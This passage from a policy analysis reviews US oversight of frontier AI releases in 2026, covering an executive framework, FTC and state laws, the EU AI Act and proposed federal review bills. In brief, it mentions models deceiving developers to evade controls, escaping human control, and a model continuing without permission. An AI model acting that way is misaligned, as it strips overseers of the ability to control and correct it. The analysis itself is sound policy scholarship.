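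Conner is especially worried about favoritism. An administration could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold up a model while letting through a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened. In October, Conner added in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

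Critics outside the left also make this charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary than Biden's policy.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to the order, which requires nothing and disclaims any power to license. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have done more, because a permitting system needs a statute and courts would quickly block one created without it. Hoefer calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, argued that the government did not need coercive power because the leading developers already let the testing center examine their models.

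The practical case for the framework as a first step is also that it gives agencies with secret knowledge time to examine a model and defenders time to patch. The Congressional Research Service says such a window could help the government detect vulnerabilities and possible abuses earlier, but that the benefit depends on whether major developers take part, how narrowly officials define the criteria and whether 30 days is long enough.

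These views are best judged by what happens to a developer that refuses. A licensing law would make releasing the model illegal, while refusing would have no consequences under the 2026 order alone. In Anthropic's case, however, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict access, lifted the controls after negotiations and kept the option of requiring a license again. This was very close to literal licensing. The legal argument in Just Security is little reassurance here, because the government did not need the order to stop the models.

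OpenAI's case is less clear. The company could legally have gone ahead on June 26, and its statement shows that it would have preferred to, but doing so would have been a large risk. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and Anthropic's experience had just shown how losing the government's favor could hurt a company.

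Conner's description therefore fits June 2026 well, but it is less certain that it describes a permanent system. Both interventions came before the framework existed and ended within three weeks, and it is unclear whether officials have held up any model since August. The messages clearing trusted partners continued until at least mid-September, so the government has kept some control over who gets a covered model first, which is a narrower power than deciding whether the public gets it at all.

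A real licensing system would be better for developers in one respect, because they could read the criteria in advance, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal if they lost. TechCentral.ie quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, who complains that the United States still has no "statutory, predictable process" for judging the security of frontier models. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses its reasons and a court can review them.

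### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects to the benchmark itself, arguing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. With no outside expert in the process, nobody could catch a mistake. If the NSA's testers used a poor prompt, a very capable model might score just below the threshold. The developer would then learn that its model is not covered, the government would have no reason to ask for further access under the framework, and the error might be discovered only after an attack.

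Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term technical work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their operating rules restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. The Defense Department would designate them as assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. She compares this to the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorize it.

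She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. This would partly address Conner's fear of favoritism. A political party's headquarters would be unlikely to qualify under criteria written for companies that run power grids or hospitals, and a hospital that officials turned down could check whether it had met them.

The proposed assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of these centers. The officials who review the models also want to use them. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency might be tempted to overlook a flaw in a model it needs, or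 to keep a useful ability to itself for longer than defenders would like. An assessor that depends on the Defense Department for future work may be slow to object.

Liu's plan would also leave developers unsure of the threshold. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests secret but publish a rough first screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. The two proposals would work well together. A public rule would determine which models to examine, and a second set of experts would check the secret results. Neither proposal would have changed what happened in June, when the government acted before it had a benchmark.

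## The legal duties that bind developers now

The export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 do not require anyone to test a model. If a developer skipped a test it had promised, or released a model that had done badly on one, officials would mainly have to rely on consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead their customers, and on state frontier model laws, which require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Of the state laws, only California's was in force by December 2026. None of these laws forbids a release simply because the model failed a test.

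### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the usual test for deception, as Bullock and colleagues describe it, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning important enough to affect a customer's decision. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

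Suppose a company states on its website that outside experts test every new model for biological risks before launch, and the company then launches one that no outsider has tested. The FTC could demand the test records and use them to show that the statement was false. The company might reply that people who use a chatbot to write letters don't care about biology tests. That defense is fairly weak, because the FTC normally presumes that a company's express claims matter to its customers.

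Most safety promises are less definite. A company's claim to "take safety seriously" is hard to disprove, and courts tend to treat such phrases as ordinary boasting. The 2023 commitments are more specific, but they set no minimum amount of testing, so a company could do very little and still claim to have kept them. Companies can also change a policy openly. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, it published the new policy, so it would be hard to argue that later customers were misled.

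Deception law also does little to restrain a developer that discloses a bad result. If the company reports that its model can guide beginners through growing a virus, and sells the model anyway, it has not misled anyone about that danger. The FTC would have to argue that the release was unfair. It would then have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

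The FTC can act on likely harm, so it would not have to wait for an attack. Bullock and colleagues think it could also pursue a developer whose product criminals foreseeably misuse. They compare this with the FTC's data security cases, in which the agency argued that failing to protect customers' data was unfair. Most of those cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. In several others, companies had to delete models built with illegally collected data.

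But these cases concerned customers' own data. Bullock and colleagues cite commentators who consider the law an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. For such dangers, a court would have to weigh the everyday benefits to millions of users against a small and disputed chance of disaster.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It can obtain an order, then seek fines if the company disobeys it. A developer that skips a test might therefore pay little at first, but the order could require regular testing and audits.

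### The FTC inquiry and the states' lawsuits

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC had opened the inquiry that summer and, two weeks after confirming it, sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

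In demands of more than 50 pages each, the FTC seeks records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A deception case compares what a company told customers, which the marketing materials show, with what it knew, which the internal incident records could show.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. Such liability would cover harm before release, although it is not obvious that a company whose systems an agent breaks into counts as a consumer. When the FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

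States can enforce their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. On October 14, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The suits are mainly about self-harm, delusions and bad medical advice, although Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that they also cite cybersecurity incidents.

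The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a much broader demand that OpenAI stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That order would be stricter than any of the state AI laws. A judge may hesitate to grant it because there is no agreed test for alignment and the states have not yet proved their allegations.

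### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it was the first state law on frontier AI safety, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that later training counts toward the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

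These developers must manage "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

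A large developer has to publish a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. The plan describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators. It also describes how the company reviews the results before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company chooses the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one.

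The developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing it. Doing the same today with a model above the compute threshold would probably break this rule. The act exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a company could hardly claim this exemption for a product it sells to the public.

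Models that stay inside the company are also partly covered. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would have to fit that last category to count.

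SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general depends on what companies publish and what employees are willing to report. The act forbids developers from punishing safety staff for reporting violations to the attorney general. Those employees may be the state's best source of evidence, since they can compare a published summary with the original results.

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents or failing to follow its own plan. A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including publishing a basic report, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

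### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". JD Supra, a legal news site, noted that regulators or courts would have to work out what "unreasonable risk" meant. Even so, the ban would have given the state a legal reason to act on a bad test result.

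The amended act dropped both the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The final act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closely follows California's law, setting the same compute and revenue thresholds and requiring the same safety plan and report at release. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer these requirements at the developers' expense. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza,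 Scott and White, 2026) points out that this office can write rules. The office might use them to ask for better information, but it would struggle to use them to restore a ban that the legislature had removed.

New York does forbid release in one situation. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but the act does not require it to include test results. A developer with a current statement on file can therefore release a model even if its test results are alarming.

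### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the state House passed the bill 110 to 0. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't have to publish a safety plan or have an annual audit until a year later.

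The Illinois act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California to define large developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers must publish reports before releasing new or substantially modified models. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general share oversight and enforcement.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test its plan required, even if no employee reported it. But the audit is annual, so the discovery could come months after the release. The auditor also checks the company against a plan the company wrote, a weakness shared with the White House accord. Unlike under the accord, a bad audit in Illinois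 could give the attorney general evidence for a penalty. LegiScan's summary of the act mentions no power to stop a release.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plans and audits from 2028 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
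| Duties before or at release | Safety plan; report with test results | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Safety plan; report with risk assessments |
| Outside check | No audit; attorney general can sue | No audit; new state office and attorney general | Annual independent audit |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties |
| Release banned after a bad result | No | No; removed by amendment | None in the official summary |

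These laws have effects well beyond the three states because developers offer the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes the laws as a de facto national standard.

Two other California proposals concerned the people who would evaluate AI models. An early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defense in lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would have been voluntary, so developers could still have sold uncertified models. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and allowed the public to report misconduct by auditors, but it set no safety standard for models. Neither version specified a penalty for releasing a model after a bad test result.

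### A bad test, then a release

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. In its published plan, the company says it will not release a model that can help beginners grow a dangerous virus unless the safeguards block at least 99% of test requests for such help. The new model can give this help, and its safeguards block only 90% of the test requests. The company releases it anyway and accurately publishes both results.

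The company has broken SB 53 by not following its own plan. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but the act does not let the state withdraw the model. SB 53 leaves other remedies in place, so the attorney general might ask a court for an order under California's general law against unlawful business practices. Nobody knows whether a judge would use that law to take a model off the market. From January 2027, New York could seek a similar penalty for the same conduct.

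Now suppose the plan says only that senior managers will review the test results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They see the 90% figure, accept the risk and release the model. The company has probably broken neither state's law, although the danger is the same. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, but only to a point. The plan must describe how the company sets its thresholds, and the attorney general could argue that a plan with no real thresholds does not comply.

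| What the developer does after the bad result | California law | Federal deception law |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a clear rule in its plan and reports the result honestly | Violation | Possible case over the broken promise |
| Follows a vague plan and reports the result honestly | Probably no violation | Probably no case |
| Leaves the result out of its report and claims the model passed | Violation | Strong case if the claim mattered to customers |
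| Weakens its plan before release and publishes the change and its reasons on time | Probably no violation | Weak case |

The last row shows another way around the law. A developer may change its plan at any time if it publishes any material change, and its reasons, within 30 days. It could weaken the 99% rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new plan three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on Tuesday, but the act is unclear on this point.

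### What European officials can do

European officials have much stronger powers over a model that is already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

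Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release. But under Articles 92 and 93 of the act, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model and, where necessary, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% would be $60 million.

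### Efforts to override the state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and members of both parties had drafted a bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm. The Colorado law is a different kind of rule from the laws on frontier models, so defeating it in court would not automatically defeat them.

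Congress could also replace the state rules with stronger federal ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting system. But if Congress overrode the three laws without replacing them, a developer that ignored its own safety plan would no longer face a penalty for that alone. To act against the developer, the FTC would have to prove that the broken promise was deceptive or the release unfair.

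## Proposals for mandatory review before release

The state laws do not let officials keep a model off the market because of a test result, but Congress could give federal officials that power. Several bills would partly do so. The officials would have to decide how bad a result must be to justify this, and neither companies nor governments have agreed on an answer.

### Why a test is not yet a standard

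Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. To turn that result into a standard, someone has to choose a cutoff, such as allowing two successes but not three, and there is no obvious reason to draw the line there. The risk implied by a given score also depends on the safeguards and on what attackers can already download. Setting a standard for biology is even harder because nobody can ethically ask beginners to grow a dangerous virus with a model's help. Testers instead use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, then have to guess how well a good score predicts a model's usefulness for making real weapons.

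The federal testing center's draft guidance on misuse, first published in July 2024, advises developers to identify how people might misuse a model, decide how much risk to accept, measure the risk, and delay release until it is under control. Because each developer sets its own limit, two companies could follow the guidance, get the same result and make opposite decisions about release. A second draft, from early 2026, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests. It should make scores easier to compare, but it does not set a score that would rule out release.

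NIST's evaluation program of July 2026 withholds its test data from developers, which makes a good score more believable but doesn't determine what score would be too high.

Members of Congress have mostly left the question to others. One House bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would have officials consult experts and then set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. The nearest thing to a general standard is in a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have auditors judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Put simply, a model would be acceptable if:

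expected benefits > chance of a catastrophe × harm it would do

If a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the chance of a catastrophe has to be below 2% for the expected benefits to exceed the expected cost. Assessors who put the chance at 1% and 3% would reach opposite decisions, and no existing test can tell those two figures apart. The formula also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. With $100 billion in benefits, a 9% chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, which is hard to defend.

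### The American AI Security Act

The most direct proposal for federal review is the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer announced on September 18, 2026, and introduced on November 10 with Lawler, a New York Republican. As MeriTalk describes it, the process would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
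2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after substantial changes, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The developer can generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy anyway.

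The NSA would have until March 31 to review a model submitted on March 1, or until April 30 if it used the extension. If it recommended a stronger filter on questions about viruses, the company could not release the model until the filter was working. But if the NSA had not finished the review by the end of April 30, the company could release the model on May 1, even if testers had found something alarming and not yet written it up.

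This last rule protects developers from an agency that blocks a model by never answering, but it also means that a shortage of reviewers leads to more releases. A similar rule in a 1938 American drug law generally let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve new drugs before they could be sold. Gottheimer's bill allows only one extension, according to *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, from the radio station New Jersey 101.5. An NSA reviewer with similar doubts would run out of time after 60 days, unless the regulations let officials reject an incomplete submission.

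The bill provides both a verifier with classified knowledge and a real consequence, but its standard is weaker because it consists largely of whatever the NSA recommends for each model. Unless Commerce's regulations were more specific, a developer would learn what it had to do only after submitting its model. The bill's list of dangers also omits a model's tendency to continue without permission, which helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and the required review would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

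### A duty to take part, but not to pass

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, and developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

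The ban on deployment applies only to developers that refuse to take part or to supply material. The program would give each participant a report on the risks it found and develop recommended precautions, but the bill does not require anyone to follow them. A developer that cooperated could therefore release a model even if the report identified serious risks. The bill is mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

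The bill would have the program estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which it defines very broadly. These include a model behaving contrary to its instructions, which every chatbot does occasionally, and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no test of a single model could predict. The bill sets no time limit for the testing, so a slow program could leave developers unsure whether they had done enough to be allowed to release a model.

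### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, released on June 4, 2026, relies on published safety plans and private audits. A large developer would publish a plan that sets its own risk thresholds, and a report on each new model before or at release. These requirements are close to California's law, but the draft has stronger enforcement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The U.S. attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. If a company promised not to release a model whose safeguards block less than 99% of dangerous requests, and then released one that blocks 90%, a judge could perhaps order it to withdraw the model.

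The draft would also let the Commerce Department set risk thresholds by regulation, so officials could eventually replace the companies' own limits. Developers would have a year to publish their plans, and both the plans and the regulations would lapse three years after the act became law. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That provision has no delayed start date, so the state rules might be gone for up to a year before the federal ones applied.

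At least twice a year, auditors licensed by the testing center would check whether the developer had followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Judging the plan itself goes further than the Illinois audit. But when an auditor recommends a fix, the developer only has to describe what action, "if any", it has taken in response. The draft's penalties cover failing to hire an auditor, denying it access, misleading officials and failing to report or keep records, but not ignoring the auditor's advice.

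The sponsors later introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act*, dated July 22, would require yearly audits of large developers' compliance with their own plans. A licensed assessor would also have to judge whether the plans are adequate, including for models used internally, but only for developers that over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. The computation threshold would need to fall, not rise, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation.

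| | American AI Security Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Covered foundation models", subject to Commerce Department rules | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold; audits only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Who examines them | NSA | Energy Department | Licensed private auditors |
| Timing | Before release or redeployment after major changes; 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Developer must be taking part before release; no time limit on tests | At least twice a year, not tied to releases |
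| What can stop a release | Not carrying out NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Refusing to take part or to hand over material | Possibly a court order, if the release breaks the developer's own plan |
| Status | Referred to two House committees | Referred to a Senate committee | Discussion draft; one part introduced as the FRONTIER Act |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Senate had not acted on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by late June 2026, nine months after sending it to committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation, objected to overriding state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers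 Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The FRONTIER Act would override less state law, but it would still displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong.

The White House is also skeptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. A stronger Senate proposal lapsed with the previous Congress, after senators introduced it only two weeks before the session ended. It would have created a federal office to evaluate models and banned the deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

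### The case for compulsory review

Gottheimer mainly argues that cooperation works only with companies that want to cooperate. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), published by his office, he accepts that responsible developers worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but says "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". The record partly supports him. The leading developers do submit models for testing, but Meta, for example, was not in either public announcement of agreements with the testing center, and the voluntary framework does not cover models with published weights.

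Mandatory review would also ease the competitive pressure that makes voluntary pledges to pause hard to keep. If the law required every American developer to wait, none would fall behind another by waiting.

The events of June 2026 may be the best argument for a statute, because even a developer that dislikes federal review might prefer a law to another letter from the Commerce Department.

### Capacity, delay and cost

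Compulsory review would fail if the government could not carry it out. The testing center has a regular budget of $10 million, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill authorizes no money for its program. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is more realistic. It authorizes $100 million a year for the center for three years, which Congress would still have to appropriate, and lets the center charge large developers fees. Drug companies have paid the FDA similar fees since 1992. Fees can make an agency too dependent on the companies it oversees, but they are a practical way to pay for reviewers.

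The choice of reviewing agency also matters. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Energy Department has national security researchers and some of the world's most capable supercomputers, but expects objections to an energy agency approving AI products. The NSA has hacking expertise but would need help from other agencies on biology.

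There are few developers, but each releases models often. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on July 9, 2026, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 56 days later. A full 60-day review of each would have kept the NSA reviewing one company's models almost continuously. Reviewers could save time by examining only what had changed since the last version, and a good definition of "substantial modification" would exempt minor updates from review.

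Opponents also fear that delay would help China. The British institute estimated that the leading closed models were four to seven months ahead of Chinese ones in hacking. A 60-day review would use up about a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day review half as much. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer could use the model internally and train its successor during the review. The lead in research would barely change, although American companies would earn less from it and their customers would get the best tools later. Gottheimer answers that the country can "win the race the right way". A more convincing answer is that a month's delay is a small loss if reviewers find a serious flaw. The delays would add up to a large loss over many years if reviewers seldom found one, and nobody knows how often they would.

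Mandatory review could hurt smaller developers more, since it costs them a larger share of their income. Most of the proposals therefore exempt developers below a revenue or spending threshold. These exemptions can be too broad. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had spent billions of investors' money on a frontier model but earned less than $50 million would not have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill exempts too few developers. It has no revenue threshold, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" or "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use, so a small firm that retrained a large published model could have to join the federal program.

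Large companies may also gain by shaping the rules. Biometric Update reports that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has repeatedly warned that the biggest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026. Congress needs technical advice from developers, but it also needs its own experts who can tell when that advice is self-serving.

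### Political misuse

Officials who can delay a model's release can use that power to punish a company. This is a practical concern because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has had a dispute with Anthropic. Under the American AI Security Act, NSA officials could recommend changes that are expensive or impossible to make, and the deadline would not protect a developer if those recommendations arrived on time.

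The usual reply to this objection is to write limits into the law. Congress could confine the review to named dangers, require officials to give reasons, and let a company appeal quickly to a court. The objection is a better reason to draft the law carefully than to have no law, since officials used export controls against Anthropic without such a law. Vague definitions would be the greatest danger. If a bill counted harm to civil liberties or economic competition as a safety risk, an administration could find a reason to object to almost any model.

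### Models that people can download

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill expressly covers models with published weights, because its definition of deployment includes open-source releases. Reviewers would have to assess these models as if they had no safeguards.

Supporters of open models object that many researchers and small companies depend on them, and that American restrictions would leave the field to Chinese developers. The second point is strong because an American agency cannot make Moonshot AI submit a model it builds in China. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, MeriTalk reports, but it would not stop criminals from using them. Compulsory review can therefore prevent an American company from being the first to release a model with a dangerous ability, but if a foreign developer releases one a few months later,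 review will only have delayed the ability's spread. That delay would still give defenders time to fix their software.

### The rule against prior restraint

Courts could strike down a review law even if it worked well. Under the First Amendment, they are especially hostile to "prior restraint", which includes rules that require official permission to publish. The Supreme Court wrote in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that any such system faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

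Much depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. The closest cases concern software:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), appeals judges held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.
- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.
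- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

The government would rely on the reasoning in *Corley*. That reasoning seems fairly strong for an agent that breaks into computer networks, which is much more like a tool than a pamphlet. It is weaker for a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin, since an explanation is speech in the ordinary sense. Weights are harder to classify. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way, though researchers do learn from studying them.

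If the courts did treat a release as speech, the outcome could depend on the review's procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short fixed period, go to court themselves and prove their case there. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, it struck down a Chicago system in which 50 to 57 days could pass before a film's case reached a judge. The fixed deadline in the American AI Security Act helps, but its 60-day maximum is longer than the period the Court rejected for films.

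Judges might allow more time when the danger is a weapon. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. No court has ruled on a licensing law for frontier models. A law limited to a few defined abilities, with a short review and a quick hearing before a judge, would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

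### Private auditors, liability and shutdown orders

Congress could avoid some of these difficulties by licensing private auditors, who can hire faster and pay better than a federal agency. Because they do not grant permission to publish, they also raise fewer First Amendment concerns. Gottheimer's objection about security clearances would matter less if auditors did most of the work and left the classified questions to officials.

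Independence is the harder problem, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Obernolte–Trahan draft has conflict-of-interest rules, and the testing center could revoke the license of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be unsafe. But the draft also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would have to show willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. This protection might persuade more firms to become auditors while removing one of their best reasons to be careful.

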